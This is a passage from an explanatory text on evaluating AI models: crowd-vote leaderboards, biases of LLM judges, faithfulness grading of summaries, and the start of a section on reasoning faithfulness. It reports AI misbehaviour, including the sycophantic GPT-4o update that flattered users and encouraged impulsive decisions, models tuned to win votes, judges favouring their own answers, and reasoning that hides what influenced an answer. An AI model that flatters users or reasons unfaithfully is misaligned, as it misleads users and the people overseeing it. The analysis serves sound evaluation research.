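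Users may also want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings, which are updated after every vote, and only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. But much of the mismatch could be noise. The average user contributed 59 prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared an average of only about six times per user. Rankings based on so few votes would differ even if everyone had the same taste.

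To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check the answers in 160 comparisons and vote again. The visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. As with HealthBench's physicians, chance could account for much of this agreement. GPT-4 Turbo was in every comparison, and the experts preferred it in 82% to 89% of cases, compared with 76% to 81% for the visitors. If two people picked it at random at their recorded rates, with no ties, they would agree 67% to 75% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the visitors' extra disagreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

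### Length, formatting and tone

Voters' errors can change the ranking if they consistently favour one kind of answer. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published a method for estimating how much style affects the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added style to the rating formula:

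log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (style weight × style difference)

The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together, so a model's adjusted rating reflects how it would do against an answer in the same style. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

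The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer to the tenant may be longer because it explains the notice period, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate useful explanation from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments. For example, an experimenter could show some visitors an answer with headings and others the same answer without them.

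The first version also did not control for tone. In a later analysis, Arena, as the site is now called, used a model to label how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point rating advantage. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask to be insulted for fun. Controlling for tone and emojis lowered the rank of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. This analysis is also observational, so some of the positive answers may have won because they were better.

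*Style Over Substance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that raters can value presentation above accuracy. Its raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking about each quality separately made model judges better at assessing factual accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve crowd workers' assessments. A separate question about accuracy can't help much if a rater doesn't know which claims are false.

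### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

Some developers can also choose which results to publish. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and were allowed to keep all but the best result private. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

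A measured rating is partly luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Their simulation suggested much bigger gains from testing many versions, but the paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

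The operators of LMArena, as the site was then called, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they add that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. They argue that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

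The operators are probably closer to the truth about luck. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 such copies would at first score about 20 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, but more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. Today's leaders have tens of thousands of votes and much smaller margins of error, so luck should have little effect on their scores.

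Choosing the best version is harder to defend, because it assumes that the version voters like most is also the most useful. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's rank later fell when Arena controlled for tone. More votes would have measured its popularity more precisely, but would not have shown whether it was more useful.

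Access to the site's data can help a developer in the same way. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with real voters.

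LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not adopt the main recommendation, which was to publish every score. Willison had criticised the operators' first reply for avoiding this point, since the public could also have learned from the hidden scores how well a company's other attempts had done.

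The site has since become a business. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, by June 2026 it had collected more than 10 million votes and was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other companies. Some of its customers therefore have a direct interest in its rankings. *DSArena* (2026) applies the same method to specialised work. It collects blind votes on complete data-science reports, along with the voters' reasons and a record of how the analysis ran, which makes it easier to see what people are rewarding.

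### Model judges in place of voters

Developers who change a model every day can't wait for thousands of visitors to vote, so many use a model judge instead. An early example was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that the Chatbot Arena researchers released in 2023 with GPT-4 as the judge. According to figures cited in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% to 82% of the time, so model judges looked about as good as another human voter.

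More recent judges don't always do that well on real votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested a range of judges on 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena. The best one picked the same answer as the visitor 74.2% of the time. Some of the disagreements must reflect visitors' mistakes and differences in taste, so no judge could reach 100%.

Matching the voters is also a limited goal. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found no correlation between model judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. A judge could predict votes well because it shares the voters' bias toward polished answers.

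#### Position

Many judges favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Researchers usually test for this by presenting the same two answers in both orders. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang, Hou and Yang found that the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the order changed. The much more capable MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

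Evaluators can randomise the order of the answers, which prevents position from consistently helping one model. They can also run every comparison in both orders and count a tie when the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgments but removes wins that depended only on position. Swapping the order can't correct a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for the longer answer.

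#### Length and formatting

AlpacaEval, another early benchmark, has 805 instructions and a judge that compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benchmark was easy to manipulate through length. The baseline model's win rate was 23% when it was told to be concise and 64% when it was told to be wordy, though both should have been near 50%. The paper's correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and predicts what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. This narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. That ranking did not yet control for length, so the judge had apparently favored longer answers even more than Arena's voters did.

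Better judges have reduced this bias but not removed it. Yang, Hou and Yang added generic filler to answers and measured a bias of 55% for Qwen3 1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax's models. Controlling for length also does not correct for other features of style. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models trained to predict human preferences favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data is enough to create a strong bias.

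#### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), one reason is that models tend to prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is very predictable to it. But a strong model may often pick its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts with those of other models. It finds that the style of the answers and the judge's training data both affect the bias.

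Yang, Hu and colleagues compared answers of similar quality instead. Twenty models each answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers. The procedure was as follows:

1. Select pairs of answers to the same question whose average scores differ by no more than 0.25 points out of 10.
2. Ask each model to judge pairs that include its own answer, in both orders, and count how often it picks its own answer both times.
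3. Ask the same model to judge equally good pairs by other models, and count how often it picks one particular answer both times.
4. Subtract the second share from the first. The result is the self-preference bias.

The third step is included because some judges are more consistent than others, regardless of who wrote the answers. The table shows five of the 20 models. Its last column gives the share of correct choices when one answer was clearly better.

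| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks another model's answer | Self-preference | Right in clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

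Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer. A bias near zero does not by itself make a model a good judge. Llama 3.2 3B looked neutral only because its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, and it did no better than chance in clear cases.

To reduce self-preference, Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. In tests on four models with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat but averaged less than 20% for the other three.

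Using a judge from a different model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers often train models on text written by other companies' models. If the answering model was trained on text from the judge's family, the judge may favour its own family's style, a problem called *preference leakage*. Evaluators usually can't rule this out because most developers don't disclose their training data. The study of 20 models doesn't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by related models, and it also uses model judges to measure whether answers are equally good.

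Another remedy is to use several judges and compare their verdicts. Google recommends this, along with separate judges for separate criteria, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Majority voting helps most when judges make independent mistakes, but Yang, Hou and Yang found that their mistakes aren't independent. Accuracy was 46.3% when Qwen3 1.7B was asked once, 47.5% when it was asked three times and 48.2% when it was asked five times. Panels of models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. If every judge on a panel favors long answers, the majority vote will too. Disagreements between judges can still help choose which comparisons a person should check.

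### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model very *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

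OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.13 lower overall (0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13), so training discourages it. At a weight of 40%, it scores 0.08 higher (0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.08), so training encourages it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

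The tests before release had the same gap. Automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

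The A/B tests may have measured users' preferences correctly, but they relied on the same kind of immediate reaction as the new reward signal, so they could not independently check it. The testers' vague unease was better evidence in this case, even though it came from far fewer people and was not quantified.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to the evaluations it uses to decide whether to release a model, and would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction.

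### Being preferred and being useful

Preference is a reasonable guide to helpfulness when users can judge an answer on the spot. Someone who asks for a funnier birthday message knows whether the new one is funnier. The tenant can't judge legal advice that way, because spotting a mistake would take the knowledge they were asking for. They may vote for an answer that confidently says they can leave tomorrow, then lose their deposit by following it. Experts would catch more of these mistakes, but they would still be judging the advice before anyone acted on it.

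People's impressions of AI help can differ from its results, even after they have used it. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The trial used early-2025 tools, and current ones may well save time, but it shows that even experts can misjudge whether tools speed them up or slow them down. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers as higher in quality.

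A developer could measure usefulness more directly by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and, with their permission, contacting them later to find out what happened. For the lease question, the developer could ask after two months whether the tenant had moved out, what it cost and whether they had needed other help. Without random assignment, tenants with easier cases might be more likely to use one version. The follow-up would cover advice that sounded good but failed and unwelcome advice that turned out to be right.

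Such studies are slow and raise privacy concerns, and many people won't reply. The results are also noisy, since a landlord's decision depends on much more than a chatbot's answer. Return visits are easier to count, but they are a poor substitute, since a tenant may come back because the advice worked or because it didn't. A developer could still follow up with a small sample of users to check whether the version that won more votes also led to better outcomes.

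## Scoring faithfulness to a source: summaries and grounded answers

Legal advice to a tenant is hard to grade because the outcome comes much later. If the tenant uploads the lease and asks for a summary, a grader can at least compare each statement with the document. *Source faithfulness* means that the documents a system received support everything in its output. Researchers also call this *grounding*, and they call unsupported content a *hallucination*. Source faithfulness differs from reasoning faithfulness, which is about whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer.

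A faithful statement can be false. Suppose the lease allows the landlord to enter at any time, but local law requires a day's notice. "The landlord can come in without notice" is faithful to the lease but wrong about the tenant's rights. If the system instead writes "The landlord must give a day's notice", that is true but unfaithful, because the lease doesn't say it. If the task was to summarise the lease, the grader should fail the second statement, even though the tenant would probably prefer it. A system that adds facts from memory will sometimes add wrong ones, and the reader can't tell which they are.

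### Splitting the output and checking each part

Most faithfulness graders follow the same steps:

1. *Split* the output into sentences, or into smaller claims that each state one fact.
2. *Find the evidence* for each claim in the source.
3. *Label* each claim, for example as supported or unsupported.
4. *Combine* the labels into one score.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their judges an example in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. The source contains only the statements that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradicted, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

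The same steps measure truth instead of faithfulness if the evidence comes from outside the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four such methods to summaries. One of them, FActScore (2023), reports the share of facts that the evidence supports. Another runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each fact. The sentence about a day's notice would pass a web search but fail a check against the lease.

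Language models are good at splitting text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Of these, 409 matched the response and 397 made sense on their own. The model missed only three claims.

Deciding how finely to split a text into claims is harder. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that very small claims often lose their context, while errors are harder to locate in broader ones. For example, "Tenants may keep a cat if the landlord agrees in writing" could become "Tenants may keep a cat" and "The landlord must agree in writing". The first claim is wrong, although the original sentence was right. Their method attaches such conditions to the claim as qualifiers. Prompts can also help. *MaxIM* (2026) prompts the model to replace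 pronouns with names, and *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) prompts it to keep negations and conditions and to leave out trivial claims such as "the team existed".

Models also differ in how many claims they find in a text. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from articles to measure how many of them a summary covers. GPT-4o found an average of 22.4 claims per article, and Gemma-27b found 14.0. If a grader reports the share of supported claims, one unsupported claim lowers the score by 4.5 percentage points with the first count and 7.1 with the second.

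### Inference, paraphrase and background knowledge

The labels themselves also require judgement. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, list sentences that human annotators had accepted as faithful but that contained an error:

- The source says "the ayes have it", and the summary says the resolution passed unanimously. The source establishes only a majority.
- The source reports a recommendation to approve a housing deal, and the summary says the city will provide the land.
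- The source describes a disorder as autosomal recessive, and the summary adds that it is rare. That may well be true, but the source doesn't say so.

Evaluators differ on how much a faithful sentence may add to what the source states. The strictest prompt from Jacovi and colleagues allows world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial" and requires a quotation that fully supports the sentence. The judge prompt in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) also accepts what a reader can directly infer. If a twelve-month lease starts on 1 March, both should accept that it ends in February. "You can't leave before Christmas" is less clear, because it depends on the lease having no early-exit clause.

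Some tasks need exceptions to the rule that the source must support every claim. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short advertising texts that a model had written from hotel descriptions. They didn't count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, though nothing in the description supported them. A judge that isn't given this exception would flag many acceptable texts.

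### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a summary of the lease has three sentences. It gives the rent and the ban on pets correctly, but says the tenant must give 30 days' notice when the lease says 60. With 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, there are two common ways to combine the labels:

strict rule: minimum of (1, 0, 1) = 0

mean: (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

Faithfulness requires the source to support every sentence, so the strict rule matches its definition. But like an all-must-pass rubric, the rule needs a very reliable judge. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it fails about 40% of fully faithful ten-sentence summaries.

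The table extends this example to other lengths. It assumes that the judge catches 70% of unsupported sentences and that each unfaithful summary has exactly one.

| Sentences | Faithful summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 86% | 27% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 60% | 19% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |

The judge checks individual sentences equally well in every row, but its verdict on the whole summary becomes less informative as the summary gets longer. It also fails more of the unfaithful summaries as they get longer, but often because it wrongly flags a faithful sentence.

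The mean is much less sensitive to false flags, but averaging can hide a serious mistake, such as the wrong notice period. A system can also raise its mean by padding. Adding seven safe sentences to the three-sentence summary lifts the score from 0.67 to 0.90 without fixing anything.

The strict rule instead rewards systems for saying very little. If a system gets each sentence right 99% of the time, 97% of its three-sentence answers are fully faithful, but only 82% of its twenty-sentence answers are.

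### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, uses the strict rule and is designed to guard against such short answers. Jacovi and colleagues built it from 1,719 tasks, half of them private. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The tasks don't require mathematics, complex reasoning or specialist knowledge, so borderline inferences should be less common than in much real work.

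The first version used three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's score was the share of its answers that each judge passed, averaged across the three. The judges rated their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias to about a third, but it doesn't make the judges equally strict. On the public tasks, Gemini passed 69.2% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o passed 50.1%.

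The researchers chose prompts by testing seven for each judge on about 400 human-labeled answers. The table shows six of the 21 combinations of judge and prompt, with J calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Method | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole answer at once | 94% | 1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | Each sentence, with quoted evidence | 53% | 12% | 0.35 |
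| GPT-4o | The same, with stricter instructions (chosen) | 32% | 17% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same strict prompt (chosen) | 56% | 5% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Each sentence, in a simple list (chosen) | 45% | 11% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One part of the answer at a time | 21% | 22% | 0.57 |

This is good evidence for checking answers sentence by sentence. When GPT-4o judged whole answers, it missed nearly every ungrounded one. The chosen prompts still missed between a third and just over half of them. Only 62 of the answers were ungrounded, so these rates have margins of error of about 12 percentage points.

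The researchers chose prompts by macro F1, so for Claude they picked a prompt with a J of 0.44 over one with a J of 0.57. The rejected prompt caught far more ungrounded answers but also failed twice as many grounded ones. Because most answers in the test set were grounded, those extra failures lowered its macro F1.

### Faithful answers that don't help

Suppose a user uploads a financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. Jacovi and colleagues give an example of a fully grounded but useless reply: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." To keep such answers from scoring well, they added a separate check. Each of three judges compares the answer with a baseline answer and decides whether it follows the user's instructions. If all three find a major problem, the answer counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful to the source.

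Disqualifying answers that all the judges found inadequate lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The check probably still misses most inadequate answers. In a test on 450 labelled answers, the three judges had miss rates of 63%, 74% and 81%, apparently for answers that should have been disqualified. If so, the panel catches at most 19% of them, because all three judges must agree and the most lenient one misses 81%. The researchers required agreement so that the check would remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

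*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related benchmark, FACTS Multimodal, that measures completeness more directly. For each question about an image, people list the facts that a good answer must contain. An answer passes only if it covers these essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% against 58.8%), but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%) and came out slightly ahead overall (46.9% against 44.1%). A grader that checked only for contradictions would have put GPT-5 first. Measuring completeness this way takes more human work, because people have to write a list for every question.

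### New judges for the same tasks

Cheng and colleagues also introduced FACTS Grounding v2, which keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises the judge prompt. They tested the new judges on 320 answers with human ratings. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and GPT-5 passed 22. Gemini failed 17% of the grounded answers and GPT-5 failed 27%. The resulting J values are 0.32 for Gemini and 0.40 for GPT-5.

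These values are no higher than those in the first test, but the new test set was harder. With the first version's prompt, the three old judges passed 71% to 85% of the ungrounded answers in the new set, compared with 32% to 56% in the original test. As with PaperBench's judge, error rates depend on the answers being checked, so old rates may not hold for a new generation of models.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. GPT-5 passed 72% of the ungrounded answers with the old prompt and 32% with the revised one, which the researchers describe as slightly modified. But the revised prompt also raised the share of grounded answers that GPT-5 failed from 7% to 27%.

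Scores under the new judges are lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 results with 74.2%, while LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a company-reported 87.8% for a preview of the same model. Stricter judging probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.2 was first in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

That may be close to the highest score possible with these judges. If their error rates on the test set applied to every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%. The rates clearly don't apply to every model, because o4-mini scored 29.3%, which is below that minimum. The 78% ceiling is also uncertain because some answers that the human raters considered grounded but the judges failed may contain real errors that the raters missed.

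### Do people apply the strict rule?

Many faithfulness benchmarks store one human verdict per summary, on the assumption that it follows the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call *averaging bias*.

The four benchmarks had no label for each sentence, so the researchers had five open-weight models judge the sentences. They then took the minimum and the mean of each judge's labels and calculated how strongly each correlated with the stored label. If people followed the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match their verdicts perfectly. If the mean matches at least as well as the minimum, that suggests people were averaging across sentences.

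Mistakes by the judge could produce the same pattern, because one false flag changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely moves the mean. The researchers therefore calculated how often a judge could err before the test became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, any rate below 50% was acceptable. After labelling 492 sentences by hand, the researchers estimated that the judges' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, each below the limit for its benchmark.

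The mean matched the stored labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers also reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled "faithful" but contained sentences that all five judges flagged. The correlations in the table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
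|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The percentages in the last column (50% to 89%) cover only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they are not error rates for human labels as a whole. On AggreFact-CNN, such sentences appeared in just 2% of the summaries labeled "faithful".

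The review shows convincingly that the benchmarks contain wrong labels. The evidence that people average is weaker, for a different reason on each of three benchmarks:

- HaluEval has the clearest gap, but its labels don't come from annotators' verdicts. It counts original reference summaries as faithful and deliberately altered versions as unfaithful. Its errors are mostly flaws in the references, such as leftover website text.
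- On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the hand-checked sentences were fragments or unclear, which left only 28 usable ones. For two judges, a rule that passes a summary if *any* sentence is supported matched the labels even better than the mean. Nobody would defend that rule, so the comparison says little about how people decide.
- On AggreFact-CNN, the margins of error for all five judges' error rates extend above the 17.5% limit. Some of its labels also come from annotators who marked individual errors, with any marked error making the summary unfaithful. Those labels already follow the strict rule.

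The manual review also has limits. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves. They hid the judges' verdicts, but because they labelled only flagged sentences, they still knew what the judges had decided. Mixing in some unflagged sentences would have prevented this.

Annotators could also produce mean-like labels by overlooking errors, without averaging. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule but misses half of all errors. A summary with one error then passes 50% of the time and one with three errors passes 12.5% of the time, so the pass rate falls as the number of errors rises. Clearer instructions could help annotators who knowingly forgive small errors, but those who overlook errors need a procedure that makes them check every sentence.

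The researchers also split sentences into about five claims each, using two datasets with human labels for each sentence, and the mean again matched the human labels better for every judge. But when they reviewed 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed only nine errors. One was a wrong resolution number, 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, which is easy to miss. This suggests that finer splitting finds more small errors but also produces more false alarms.

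People can also be too strict. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in the hotel texts. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no real error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked a passage as an error when they couldn't quickly find the matching information. Graders can easily miss errors when they give one verdict on a whole summary, and can easily report false ones when they have to search a long document for evidence.

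Model judges weren't a dependable replacement. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few, and asking the models to be more lenient increased the number of errors they marked.

### Reviewing old labels with a model's help

Another way to check human labels is to recheck the cases where models' judgments differ from them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* for two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason, and quoted the first unsupported passage they found. The two models' judgments and the original label did not all match for 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval.

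Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 cases from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval. When both models had disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller and depend on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the 100 reviewed ones.

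The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons before deciding, so the models may have swayed them. Across both sets, the reviewers agreed with 72 of 78 challenges in which one or both models reported a hallucination that the original label had not, but with only 28 of 63 challenges that a summary was consistent. The reviewers may have read strictly, but a quoted passage with a plausible explanation is also easier to accept than a statement that nothing is wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding the models' reasons from some reviewers, or by including some false reports of hallucinations with convincing reasons.

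The procedure favoured the models in other ways. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the outcome was decided by a majority vote that counted both models' judgments. The reviewers also never checked summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so agreement among all three could only rise, much as rechecking only failed answers could only raise scores on CORE-Bench.

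Still, both studies found unsupported statements in summaries labeled "faithful", and specific errors like a wrong resolution number are errors no matter how someone reads the summary. The accuracy gains are less trustworthy than the individual corrections because the gains measure how well the models match labels that the models helped to write.

### What agreement with human labels measures

If human labelers miss errors, the grader that agrees most with their labels may not be the best one. Suppose people label 800 of 1,000 summaries as faithful but overlook an error in 80 of them. A perfect grader flags all 80 and agrees with the labels 92% of the time. A second grader overlooks the same 80 errors and misjudges 50 other summaries, but it agrees with the labels 95% of the time and ranks above the perfect grader.

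High agreement is therefore evidence that a grader can replace the labelers, including where they were careless, but it isn't enough to show that the grader enforces the strict rule. Very low agreement is more informative. When GPT-4o judged whole answers, its J was 0.05, which is far too low to be explained by a few errors the labelers missed.

An evaluator who needs a strict grader should test it against labels from people who checked every sentence, noted the supporting passage, and didn't see the grader's verdict first. The evaluator can also add planted errors to the test set, for example by changing a date in a summary that people have already checked carefully. The evaluator then knows the right verdict for that sentence without relying on an annotator to notice the mistake. A changed date is probably easier to catch than "unanimously" in place of "by a majority", so the planted errors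 should also include subtle exaggerations and missing conditions.

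## Scoring whether a model's reasoning is faithful: three graders on the same data

Researchers use a method similar to planting errors in a summary when they study *reasoning faithfulness*, or whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, working through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. Developers would like to read it for signs that a model is cheating or relying on something it shouldn't, but this works only if the reasoning is faithful. A grader has no record of what went on inside the model, so it can't check this directly.

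The usual test plants a known influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these influenced cases in which it does. Code can handle the first three steps, but the last one needs a grader that can interpret text.

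### Three rates for the same transcripts

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 influenced cases. The cases came from 12 reasoning models in nine families, which answered 498 exam questions with five types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched answers in about a third of the hinted runs.

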